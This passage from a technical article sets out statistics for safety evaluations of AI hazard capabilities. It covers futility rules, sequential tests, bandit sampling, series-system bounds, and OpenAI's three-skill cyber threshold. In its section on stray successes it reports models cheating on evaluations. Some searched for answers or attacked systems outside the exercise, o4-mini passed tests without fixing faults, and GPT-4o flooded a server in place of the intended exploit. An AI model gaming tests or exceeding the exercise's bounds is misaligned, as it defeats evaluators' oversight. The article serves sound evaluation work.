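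*BOP2-ENR* (Takeda, Yimer and Kojima, 2026) extends the design to trials that enrol patients with and without a biomarker, a biological sign that may predict who benefits. If the drug looks futile in patients without the biomarker, the trial stops enrolling them and continues with the others. In one worked example, the minimum response rate is 20%, and the trial plans to enrol 40 patients without the biomarker but stops enrolling this group if two or fewer of the first ten respond. With two responses in ten, the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 20% is less than one half, which is below the cutoff of roughly 60% at that look.

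Takeda and colleagues combine two endpoints using opposite logical operators for futility and success. If success on either endpoint suffices, futility uses AND and success uses OR, so the treatment is futile only if both endpoints fail. If the treatment must be both effective and safe, futility uses OR and success uses AND, so the treatment is futile if either endpoint fails.

Under the AND rule, a trial stopped for futility only if both endpoints fell below their cutoffs at the same look, which made early stopping harder. Trials with one interim analysis couldn't meet the design criteria in three of the eight scenarios that Takeda and colleagues examined, although trials with three interim analyses met them in all eight. To compensate for the stricter rule, the tuning raised the early cutoffs by lowering the constant γ from 0.35 to 0.10 in six scenarios and to 0.20 in the other two. In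 those six scenarios, (1/4)^γ at the first of four looks rose from 0.62 to 0.87, which raised the first cutoff from roughly 60% to at least 80%. An endpoint with a 75% probability of exceeding the minimum could therefore count as failing.

That adjustment makes sense in a trial whose designers mainly fear a false claim of benefit, but it would be a mistake in a hazard suite. If 19 pathways are closed and look hopeless from the start, the AND rule gives no protection, because the verdict depends on the one remaining task. A lenient standard for giving up on that task would then make it just as easy to give up on the whole suite.

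Takeda and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any futility rule. In their design, researchers can claim that the drug works for both groups only if the group without the biomarker passes every futility look. The chance of a correct claim for both therefore can't exceed the chance of passing, however the researchers set the final test. In the worked example, that ceiling is 72%. Likewise, an evaluator can't confirm an open pathway after abandoning its task. If the rule abandons a task with an open pathway 28% of the time, the evaluator will confirm that pathway at most 72% of the time, whatever standard of proof is used later.

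Some phase II papers, including BOP2 and BOP2-ENR, use "co-primary" when success on either endpoint is enough. Others, such as *A stratified adaptive two-stage design with co-primary endpoints*, follow the regulators' usage. The null hypothesis shows which is meant. If it joins the endpoints with "or", the drug must succeed on all of them.

### Why repeated looks need a correction

Each extra look at the data adds another chance of reaching the wrong answer by luck. Suppose a pathway is open, with a success rate of exactly 10%. An evaluator who plans a single test at the 5% level could clear it after 29 attempts with no success, after 46 with at most one, or after 61 with at most two. Each of these tests, used alone, has an error rate just under 5%. But an evaluator who tries them in turn, adding attempts whenever the last test didn't clear the pathway, will wrongly clear it 9.0% of the time.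 A fourth look, at 76 attempts with at most three successes, raises this to 10.3%. With no limit on the number of looks, the evaluator is certain to clear the pathway eventually.

The intersection-union test removes the need to correct for the number of tasks, but not for repeated looks at the data. Hamasaki makes the same distinction for clinical trials. Researchers correct only for the number of looks when a trial must succeed on every endpoint, and also for the number of endpoints when success on any one is enough.

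One repair is error spending, which K. K. G. Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983. The researchers decide beforehand how much of the error limit they may use up by each stage of the trial, then set the p-value threshold for each analysis so that the total error stays within the limit. They usually use little of it early, which makes the final test only slightly stricter. In Hamasaki's version of ICON7, the early test of survival needs a p-value below about 0.7%, and the final test needs one below 2.3% instead of 2.5%.

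In the example suite, an evaluator could split the 5% error allowance equally across three looks, carrying forward any part left unused because attempts come in whole numbers. The evaluator would then clear the pathway after 39 attempts with no successes, 53 with at most one, or 65 with at most two. The total chance of wrongly clearing an open pathway is just under 5%.

Error spending works best when the evaluator can plan the looks. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can look after every attempt, with no planned end. The sequence is a range of plausible success rates that is updated as testing proceeds. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout testing, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one point chosen beforehand. The evaluator clears a pathway once the whole range lies below 10%.

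A running score for each task achieves the same thing and is easier to follow. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.1 after every failure and by 0.1 after every success. The evaluator clears the pathway if the score ever reaches 20. If the true success rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. If the rate is higher, the score falls on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a non-negative score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore look as often as they like and still have at most a 5% chance of clearing an open pathway. Computing this kind of score for every possible threshold, instead of only 10%, gives the upper end of a confidence sequence.

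| Successes so far | Attempts to clear: uncorrected tests | Error spending, three looks | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 39 | 32 |
| 1 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | 65 | 82 |
| Chance of clearing an open pathway | 9.0% after three looks | just under 5% | at most 5%, however many looks |

The running score requires only three extra attempts when the model never succeeds, but each success adds about 24 to the number of failures required.

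An evaluator who checks the results repeatedly also needs protection against wrongly confirming an open pathway. The evaluator can keep a second score for each task, which triples after a success and is multiplied by 7/9 after a failure. If the true success rate is below 10%, this score tends to fall. Because any one of 20 tasks could lead to a report of "present", the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for each task from 20 to 400. Six successes in a row would be enough to reach it.

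These guarantees assume that the pathway is open under the setup the evaluator is using, and no statistical rule can determine whether a better setup exists. If the model would succeed 15% of the time with a good prompt but only 1% with a poor one, failures under the poor prompt raise the clearing score without showing anything about the good one. An evaluator who improves the setup partway through should therefore lower the clearing score to 1 if it is above 1, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The 5% limit then holds from the first setup good enough to reach the threshold, provided the evaluator hasn't already cleared the pathway under a worse one.

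### Two ways to run a suite

With these scores, an evaluator could run the suite in two ways. Under joint clearing, every task continues until all 20 look hopeless at the same interim analysis, as in BOP2's rule for two endpoints. Under separate clearing, the evaluator stops each task when that task reaches its own boundary, and the suite ends when the last task stops. Either way, the first confirmed success ends the suite with a report of "present".

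Separate clearing resembles a trial that compares several drugs with one control group. *A preplanned multi-stage platform trial for discovering multiple superior treatments* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which each drug has an upper boundary for success and a lower one for futility. A drug leaves the trial when its results cross either boundary, and the trial ends once every drug has left. Testing continues on the other drugs after one succeeds, because a second good drug is also worth finding. An evaluator who wants a full list of open pathways should also keep testing after finding one, but an evaluator who needs only a verdict on the model can stop there.

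With the same boundaries, joint clearing can never finish earlier than separate clearing. Joint clearing requires all 20 tasks to look hopeless at once, and by then each has reached its boundary, so separate clearing would already have ended. Separate clearing may end much earlier, because under joint clearing a late success can move a task back below its boundary while the evaluator waits for the others.

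Suppose a model's true success rate is 1% on every task, so all the pathways are closed. Each task has a 72% chance of reaching the clearing boundary at the earliest possible point, after 32 attempts, and the average is 43 attempts per task. But if the tasks' results are independent, the chance that all 20 clear by attempt 32 is 0.725²⁰, or about 0.2%, and the last task needs at least 107 attempts more than half the time.

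A suite finishes when its slowest task does. If *T*ᵢ is the number of attempts that task *i* needs, a suite of 20 tasks needs max(*T*₁, …, *T*₂₀) rounds. This maximum grows with the number of tasks, even if the average task needs no more attempts, because a mishap that is rare on one task becomes likely somewhere in the suite. An intersection-union test loses power for the same reason.

Separate clearing doesn't remove the wait, but it takes far fewer attempts. The 1% model takes about 850 in total, because most tasks stop early. Under joint clearing, all 20 tasks have to keep running with the slowest, so a suite that lasts 107 rounds takes 2,140 attempts. Joint clearing is also less likely to have finished by then. In 76% of suites, every task has reached its futility boundary at some point by round 107, but in only 63% do all 20 meet the futility rule in that round.

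The extra attempts under joint clearing give the evaluator more chances to detect an open pathway if other tasks are slow to clear. They don't help in the worst case, in which the model succeeds 10% of the time on one task and never on the other nineteen. Those nineteen meet the futility rule from attempt 32 onwards, so the suite ends as soon as the open task reaches its boundary. The risk of false clearance is then the same under both designs. An evaluator who wants more protection would do better to raise the boundary for every task than to keep all of them running.

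Either design can end quickly when the model is dangerous. If the model solves one task half the time, the second score reaches 400 after about 15 attempts on average, and the evaluator can then stop all other work.

Tasks take longest when the model's true success rate is close to the threshold. The multipliers 1.1 and 0.1 suit a model that succeeds about 1% of the time. If the true rate on a closed pathway is above about 4%, the clearing score tends to fall, and the evaluator may never clear the pathway. Gentler multipliers of 1.0555 after a failure and 0.5 after a success also keep the error within 5%, and they can clear a pathway with a 5% success rate in about 180 attempts on average. But a task on which the model always fails then needs 56 attempts instead of 32. With nineteen such tasks and one at 5%, separate clearing takes about 1,240 attempts on average, and joint clearing takes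 at least 3,600. If the tasks run side by side, the one slow task delays both designs unless the evaluator moves computers and staff to it as the others finish.

Rates between 5% and 10% take longer still, and at exactly 10% no test with a 5% error limit can clear the pathway more than 5% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs a maximum number of attempts for each task. If a task reaches that maximum without clearing or confirming its pathway, the evaluator has to report the pathway as undecided and can't clear the suite. Clearing the pathway because the attempts ran out would bring back the risk of a false clearance that the boundary was meant to control.

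## How many attempts it takes to clear a suite

A model that fails every attempt is the easiest to clear, but the evaluator still needs 29 failures on each task, or 580 across the example suite. Finding one clearly open pathway takes far fewer attempts. A few chance successes on harmless tasks can greatly increase the number of attempts needed to clear the suite.

### The zero-success rule

Suppose a pathway is open and the model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, *c*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *c*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ. An evaluator who clears the pathway after *n* straight failures makes a mistake that often, and less often if the true rate is higher. To keep the error within a limit α, the evaluator needs

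(1 − *c*)ⁿ ≤ α, or *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *c*)

With a threshold of 10% and a limit of 5%, the right-hand side is 28.4, which rounds up to 29 attempts. The actual error is then 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Because a verdict on the whole suite needs no correction for the number of tasks, 20 tasks take 20 × 29 = 580 attempts. An evaluator making a separate claim about each pathway must limit the error on each to 0.25%, which takes 57 attempts per task, a total of 1,140.

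| Threshold of concern | Attempts per task, suite verdict only | Total for 20 tasks | Attempts per task, separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 9 |
| 25% | 11 | 220 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 5,989 |

The threshold affects the number of attempts much more than the error limit does. Cutting the error limit to a twentieth roughly doubles the number, while cutting the threshold to a tenth multiplies it by about ten. For small thresholds, *n* is close to 3/*c*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after *n* failures and no successes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the same bound for the failure rate of a system that has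 never failed in testing, which could still be 13.9% after 20 trials or 5.8% after 50.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks, treating each prompt as a trial. Keeping the risk of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, so AdvBench, which has 520, is long enough. Kaur finds current benchmarks long enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too short for rare, catastrophic ones. In one illustration, Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 trials. Spread over the example suite, that is 5,000 attempts per task, enough to clear thresholds down to about 0.06%.

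Kaur also uses a more demanding standard, which compares how likely a run of failures is at an acceptable success rate and at a worrying one. A run of 29 failures is 21 times as likely from a model that can't do the task as from one that succeeds 10% of the time, but only 4.8 times as likely from a model with a 5% success rate as from one with 10%. Raising the second ratio to 10 would take 43 failures in a row. With 29 attempts, the chance of wrongly clearing a model that succeeds 10% of the time is still below 5%, but someone who thought beforehand that the rate was probably 5% or 10%, and not zero, should still have some doubt after 29 failures.

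### Finding one open pathway

Now suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time on one task and never on the other 19. The evaluator doesn't know which task that is, so each round consists of one attempt at each of the 20 tasks. The model needs 3.33 attempts on average to succeed on the task it can do. That means an average of 2.33 failed rounds of 20 attempts each, plus 10.5 attempts on average to reach that task in the successful round, so the first success takes about 57 attempts on average.

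The order of the attempts affects how soon the first success comes. If the evaluator instead made all 29 attempts at one task before starting the next, it would come after about 279 attempts on average, because the open task is as likely to be near the end of the list as near the beginning.

An evaluator who then concentrates on that task needs roughly 40 more attempts to confirm the pathway using the running score for open pathways. That brings the total to about 100 attempts, compared with 580 to clear a model that fails every attempt.

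Computer scientists study this problem with a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at an unknown average rate, and the player decides which arm to pull next. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, asked how many pulls it takes to decide whether the lowest average among several arms is below a fixed threshold. One of their examples is checking whether a group of crowdsourced workers includes anyone unacceptably careless. An evaluator cares about the highest success rate among the tasks instead of the lowest average, but scoring failures as 1 and successes as 0 turns one problem into the other.

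Their result uses a measure of how quickly attempts at a task with true rate *p* build up evidence that the rate isn't *c*:

d(*p*, *c*) = *p* ln(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*))

This is zero when *p* equals *c* and grows as they move apart. If a test has at most a 5% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, whatever the true rates are, the average number of attempts must be at least

2.65 / d(max *p*ᵢ, *c*) if the capability is present

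2.65 × [1/d(*p*₁, *c*) + … + 1/d(*p*₂₀, *c*)] if it is absent

The constant 2.65 depends only on the error limit. The first formula contains only the best task because one task that clearly reveals the capability is enough to conclude "present". To conclude "absent", the evaluator has to test every task separately and add up the attempts each one needs.

| True success rate on a task | What the evaluator must show | Fewest attempts on average |
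|---|---|---|
| 0% | Pathway closed | 25 |
| 1% | Pathway closed | 37 |
| 5% | Pathway closed | 159 |
| 8% | Pathway closed | 1,119 |
| 15% | Pathway open | 217 |
| 30% | Pathway open | 17 |
| 50% | Pathway open | 5 |

Clearing all 20 tasks takes a minimum of 503 attempts, or 25.15 per task, when the model fails everything. For the model with a 30% success rate on one task, the minimum is 17 attempts. Confirming a capability isn't always faster than ruling it out, though. Confirming it on a task with a true success rate of 15% takes longer than clearing several tasks that the model always fails.

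The figure of 17 also leaves out most of the search, since only an evaluator who already knew where to look could come near it. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that a test with no built-in preference among the arms (here, tasks) must try every arm some number of times, even when one bad arm would be enough to decide the result. Their bound is weak because, with 20 tasks, it is positive only for error limits below 1 in 16,000.

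Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, give a better account of the search by splitting the attempts needed to conclude "present" into two parts. The first part is the attempts needed to confirm one good arm, which grow as the error limit gets stricter. The second is the attempts needed to find it, which grow with the number of arms but shrink in proportion to the number of good ones. The example suite shows the same pattern. The first success takes about 57 attempts with one task at 30%, 29 with two such tasks, and 12 with five. The number of attempts needed to conclude "absent" was already well understood. Li and Cheung's contribution was to match the upper and lower bounds for "present", up to logarithmic factors, when several arms are good. They proved their lower bound only for error limits below 1 in 100 million, so at 5% it is a guide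 to how the number of attempts grows but doesn't give exact figures.

### Dividing the effort

Even a clever evaluator needs nearly 580 attempts, on average, to clear a model that always fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the following argument for tasks made of several milestones, and it applies here too. Suppose the evaluator's rule always clears such a model eventually, after *N*ᵢ attempts at task *i*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on task *i* and never on the others would produce the same failures, and be cleared, with probability 0.9 to the power *N*ᵢ. That probability can't average more than 5%, so *N*ᵢ must average at least 28.4. The same holds for each of the 20 tasks, so no rule can average fewer than 569 attempts in total, and the simple rule of 29 failures per task is within 2% of the best possible. The minimum of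 503 is lower because it allows a test to reach the wrong verdict on the always-failing model 5% of the time.

How attempts are divided among tasks matters when the tasks differ. For the verdict "absent", the ideal share of attempts for each task is proportional to 1/d(*p*ᵢ, *c*), so tasks with rates closest to the threshold *c* get the most. If nineteen tasks have a true rate of zero and one has a rate of 5%, that one should get about a quarter of all attempts. If its rate is 8%, it should get 70%. For the verdict "present", all attempts should ideally go to the task with the highest rate.

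An evaluator doesn't know the success rates or which verdict is correct, so the method has to work whether or not a pathway is open. Kaufmann and colleagues show that two natural methods each work in only one of these cases. For hazard tasks, the first method always tries the task with the highest plausible success rate. This is ideal for clearing a harmless suite, but when one pathway is open, it tries the other tasks too many times. The second, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each task based on the evidence so far, then tries the task with the highest draw. This soon settles on an open pathway, but if every pathway is closed, it keeps returning to the highest-scoring task and neglects the rest.

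Their own method is a small change to Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a plausible success rate for every task, given the results so far.
2. If no drawn rate reaches the threshold, discard the whole set and draw again until at least one does.
3. Make the next attempt at the task with the highest drawn rate.

Kaufmann and colleagues call this method Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law, because the evaluator always assumes that something is wrong. They prove that the share of effort spent on each task approaches the ideal if testing goes on long enough, whether or not any task would reveal the capability. When none would, the evaluator still looks for the task most likely to reveal it, and so concentrates on the tasks with the weakest evidence of safety.

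An evaluator could take the tasks in turn until one produces a success and then move effort to that task. If the pathway is open, the extra attempts confirm it, and if it is closed, the task probably has one of the higher success rates in the suite and needs the extra attempts anyway. This approach also works with the running scores, because a stopping rule that tests each arm (here, each task) separately can keep its error limit whatever the order of sampling, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

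### Stray successes

Under the zero-success rule, a single spurious pass stops the evaluator from clearing a harmless model. Suppose a model can't do any of the 20 tasks, but one attempt in 1,000 counts as a success because the grader made a mistake or the model found a loophole. The chance of no spurious passes in 580 attempts is 0.999⁵⁸⁰, or 56%, so the evaluator would fail to clear the model 44% of the time. At a threshold of 1%, which takes 5,980 attempts, the evaluator would clear it only 0.25% of the time.

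Is one in 1,000 realistic? Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models searched the internet for solutions, for instance, or attacked systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from AISI's chart, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results.

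Successful shortcuts are rarer. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes a search through the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On a benchmark of 498 software repairs, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks, or 1%, with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. The search found no such case for four other models. CAISI also found that some tasks in a set of 15 hacking tasks had loopholes, which several models used to get credit without exploiting the intended weakness. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially crafted request but instead flooded it with endless random data.

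If a grader errs at random once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator can allow for a small number of false successes. That allowance is too small when false successes cluster in one task because the model finds a loophole on one in three attempts, so the evaluator has to repair the task.

Automated judges can err more often than once in 1,000 verdicts. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, planted errors in correct solutions, and its AI judge missed them in 11 of 327 verdicts, or 3.4%. If a judge passed failed hazard attempts at that rate, a harmless model would clear a single task 37% of the time and the whole suite about twice in a billion. The planted errors were deliberately hard to spot, whereas most failed attempts at a hacking task are obvious because the model never produces the hidden string. But on tasks with written answers, such as laboratory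 protocols, a judge's error rate could be closer to that of the spreadsheet test.

The evaluator can allow for strays by planning more attempts. For one permitted success per task, the condition becomes

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 5%

where the first term is the chance of no success at the threshold and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest solution is 46 attempts, or 920 for the suite. The chance of clearing the harmless model then rises from 56% to 98%.

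| Successes allowed per task | Attempts per task | Total | Chance of clearing, 0.1% stray rate | Chance of clearing, 1% stray rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 580 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 46 | 920 | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 61 | 1,220 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 76 | 1,520 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The last column also applies to a model that really can do each task 1% of the time. All of its pathways are closed, but the zero-success rule almost never clears it.

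Planning for 29 attempts and extending to 46 only if a success turns up is an uncorrected second look at the data. It raises the chance of clearing an open pathway from 4.7% to 7.2%.

An evaluator who plans the extension from the start can legitimately get most of the savings. One such plan clears a task if there are no successes in 33 attempts. If there is exactly one, the evaluator continues to 50 attempts and clears the task if there isn't a second. The combined error is 4.98%. With a stray rate of 0.1%, this plan clears the harmless model 98% of the time, as the fixed rule of 46 does, but takes about 670 attempts on average instead of 920. The running clearing score takes about 660 on average and always clears such a model eventually, but it has no fixed maximum number of attempts.

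Reviewing each success by hand takes even less work. At a 0.1% stray rate, a harmless suite produces fewer than one success per 580 attempts on average, so there is little to read. If a success comes from a loophole, it's safer to replace the attempt with a new one than to count it as a failure, because the model might have solved the task without the loophole. Reviewers' mistakes also count toward the error limit. If they wrongly dismiss one in five genuine successes, a pathway with a true success rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 8%, and 29 attempts clear it 8.9% of the time. Getting back under the 5% limit takes 36 attempts.

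Failures need checking too, since the case for clearing a suite rests on them. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks, written for a benchmark of command-line work, that no model had passed honestly. Four could be passed only by an exploit, 14 had a broken reference solution and eight ran into infrastructure limits. Another 21 lacked proof that anyone could solve them, leaving 78 credible candidates for sound tasks that are too hard. If a faulty setup makes a hazard task impossible, 29 failures on it are not evidence about the model's ability.

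### What a clean record implies for all pathways together

The test for the suite shows only that no single pathway reaches 10%. Twenty pathways could each have a success rate of 9%, and someone who tried each one once would then have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. A record with no successes supports a stronger claim.

Suppose the model has failed all *n*ᵢ attempts at each task *i*. A set of true rates *p*₁, …, *p*₂₀ would produce that record with probability

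(1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − *p*₂₀)^*n*₂₀

For a statement with 95% confidence, the evaluator keeps every set of rates for which this is at least 5% and looks for the one with the highest chance of a success somewhere in a single round, where a round is one attempt at every pathway. To find it, write *u*ᵢ = −ln(1 − *p*ᵢ). The condition becomes *n*₁*u*₁ + … + *n*₂₀*u*₂₀ ≤ ln 20, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^−(*u*₁ + … + *u*₂₀). The problem is now like spending a fixed budget of ln 20, or about 3, on units of *u* that cost *n*ᵢ each. The cheapest units belong to the task with the fewest attempts, so the worst case spends the whole budget there and sets every other rate to zero. The result is

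chance of any success in one round ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of attempts at the least-tested task.

With 29 attempts at every task, the bound is 9.8%, the same as for one task alone. Combining 20 separate limits of 9.8%, as if every task could be at its limit at once, would have given 87%. But testing even one task too little can raise the bound sharply. If 19 tasks had 29 attempts and the last had only five, the bound would be 45%, even though the evaluator had made 556 of the 580 attempts.

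The result comes from reliability engineering. A series system fails if any of its components fails, and a success on a hazard task corresponds to a component failure. Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, in *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, credit Mirnyi and Solovyev (1964) with what was probably the first rigorous solution, and explain why only the smallest number of tests run on any one component counts. If 29 of most components were tested but only five of one, the tested components could be assembled into only five complete systems. The leftover components provide no evidence about how a complete system behaves.

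The formula assumes that successes on different pathways within a round are independent. Dropping that assumption raises the limit only slightly, from 9.8% to 10.3% at 29 attempts. No matter how the successes are related, the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of the *p*ᵢ, and the same budget argument limits that sum to ln 20 divided by the smallest *n*. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues attribute the general version to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020). The attempts at each task during testing must still be independent.

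If the record contains a few successes, the calculation gets harder. Robert Buehler proposed a general method in 1957, which ranks all possible records from best to worst and then finds the worst true rates that would still give a record at least as good as the observed one with probability 5%. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, note that this is difficult to compute for more than two components, and they justify an approximation called the Lindstrom-Madden method. It estimates the system's failure rate from all the component records, then treats that rate as if it came from testing the complete system as many times as the least-tested component was tested.

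In one of their examples, three components were tested 10, 12 and 30 times, and only the second failed, three times. The estimated reliability is 1 × 9/12 × 1, or 75%, so the method treats the record as 2.5 failures in 10 system tests. This gives a lower limit of 50% on the reliability at 90% confidence. The exact limit is between 50% and 52.5%, so the approximation is slightly conservative, as Harris and Soms prove it is for a wide class of rankings.

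For the example suite with 46 attempts per task, the method gives a bound of 9.9% if one task has had one success, and about 16% if three tasks have had one success each. The suite clears in both cases because each task is within its own allowance, but in the second case the evaluator can't say that a whole round would succeed less than 10% of the time.

Computers have made Buehler's method more practical, but a numerical search can miss the safe limit, which is the worst case over all the rates that fit the record. The system then looks safer than the evidence allows. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) avoids this by keeping every region of possible rates until the computation has ruled it out, so the limit it reports is never less cautious than the exact limit.

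### Attackers who try more than once

A real attacker can make more than one round of attempts. If the evaluator saw no success in *n* attempts at each task, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success over *r* rounds is 1 − 0.05^(*r*/*n*). With 29 attempts per task, the bound is 40% over five rounds, 64% over ten and 87% over twenty. It reaches 95% at 29 rounds, so the evaluator's results can't rule out that an attacker who tries as often as the evaluator did is very likely to succeed.

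These figures are ceilings. An attacker gains nothing from a model that can't do any of the tasks, however many rounds they make. But a ceiling of 87% offers little reassurance if the attacker can easily retry, and adding more tasks wouldn't lower it. To bring the ceiling for 20 rounds below 10%, the evaluator would need 569 failures on each task, or 11,380 in all. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold of concern from 10% to about 0.5% per attempt.

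Attackers can retry some pathways more often than others, so an evaluator can save effort by concentrating tests on those pathways. Gnedenko and colleagues extend the series formula to systems with several identical copies of a component, which here correspond to repeated tries at one pathway. If an attacker can make *r*ᵢ tries at pathway *i* and the evaluator tests it *n*ᵢ times, the ceiling is 1 − 0.05^(*r*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) for the pathway with the largest *r*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ. Suppose an attacker could probe a network 20 times but try each of the other nineteen pathways only once. With 29 attempts at every task, the ceiling is still 87%, entirely because of the network. Raising the network task alone to 580 attempts brings the ceiling back to 9.8%. This takes 1,131 attempts in total, compared with 11,600 if every task got 580.

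## Pathways made of several steps

The counts so far assume that each pathway has a single task. Most serious attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. This can save the evaluator a lot of work, because a single step that the model can't do blocks the pathway. But the evaluator has to choose which steps to rely on before seeing the results, and the argument fails if the attacker can get past the step the model can't do another way.

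### Chains and fault trees

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in a cyberattack a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises AI companies to write out these chains and look for the steps that hold attackers back most. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The steps within a chain are joined by "and", because the attacker needs every one. The chains are joined by "or", because any one of them is enough to cause the harm. With three steps in each pathway:

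present: (*A*₁ and *A*₂ and *A*₃) or (*B*₁ and *B*₂ and *B*₃) or …

absent: (not *A*₁ or not *A*₂ or not *A*₃) and (not *B*₁ or not *B*₂ or not *B*₃) and …

Here *A*₁ means the model can do the first step of pathway *A*. To claim "absent", the evaluator must find at least one closed step in every pathway.

Engineers draw this kind of structure as a fault tree, with the event they want to prevent at the top and its possible causes branching out below. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that an OR gate means any one of the causes beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. Lunt's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives the example of a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. This happens if the water doesn't come on or the system doesn't detect the fire. The water doesn't come on if the pump fails or the nozzles are blocked, and detection fails if the heat and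 smoke detectors both fail.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. The fire system has three: pump failure, blocked nozzles, and failure of both detectors. In a hazard suite, the top event is the harm and the basic events are the model's successes, so the cut set for a pathway is the list of its steps. The standard manual on the method is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

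In the calculations below, a step is open if the model succeeds on at least 10% of attempts when it starts from where the previous step ends. A pathway is open if all its steps are. This definition suits an attacker who can retry a failed step without losing earlier progress. If a model succeeds 30% of the time on each of three steps, it completes all three in a single run 2.7% of the time. The chance of completing the pathway at least once in five full runs is 13%, but with up to five tries at each step it is 58%.

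### How OpenAI used a missing skill

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) contains a real example of this reasoning. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model, here the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

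OpenAI looked at past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either pathway, and found that every incident had required the same three skills. It matched each skill with a benchmark.

| Skill | Benchmark | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional-level "capture the flag" exercises | pass@12, from 16 runs per exercise |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, 11 scenarios in simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts |
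| Working consistently, to scale up or avoid detection | CVE-Bench, 34 web application vulnerabilities | Average success rate over three attempts each |

Excellent results on all three evaluations were "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Both pathways required the same skills, so a model lacking any one of them could complete neither. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model on the "capture the flag" exercises and passed eight of the 11 network scenarios, but its CVE-Bench result fell short of the threshold. OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results along with other evidence and decided that the model was not consistent enough to count as High.

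OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) applies the same rule to the next model, the first to meet all three thresholds. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could no longer rule High out, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. On CVE-Bench, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With 34 vulnerabilities and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three runs out of 102. A model with a 90% chance of success on every run would still score 87% or lower 22% of the time, so a skill that looks missing may be present.

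OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) keeps the rule. The GPT-5.5 card (April) keeps the three benchmarks but drops the passage about three skills from the cybersecurity section. OpenAI also added a more open-ended test, in which the model searched for vulnerabilities in widely used software for days at a time.

OpenAI then argued that GPT-5.5 was below "Critical", the level above High, because the model was missing a step. It found that the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgment", which includes deciding which leads to pursue and turning a crash into a controlled attack. By September, models had saturated two of the three original benchmarks and OpenAI had retired both, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, so the bottleneck had lasted less than five months.

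### Choosing the step before or after testing

Suppose all three steps of a pathway are open, each with a success rate of exactly 10%. If the evaluator names one step in advance and tests it at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly closing the pathway is at most 5%. If the evaluator instead tests all three at that level and relies on whichever one closes, a mistake on any step wrongly closes the pathway, and with independent tests the chance of this can reach 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

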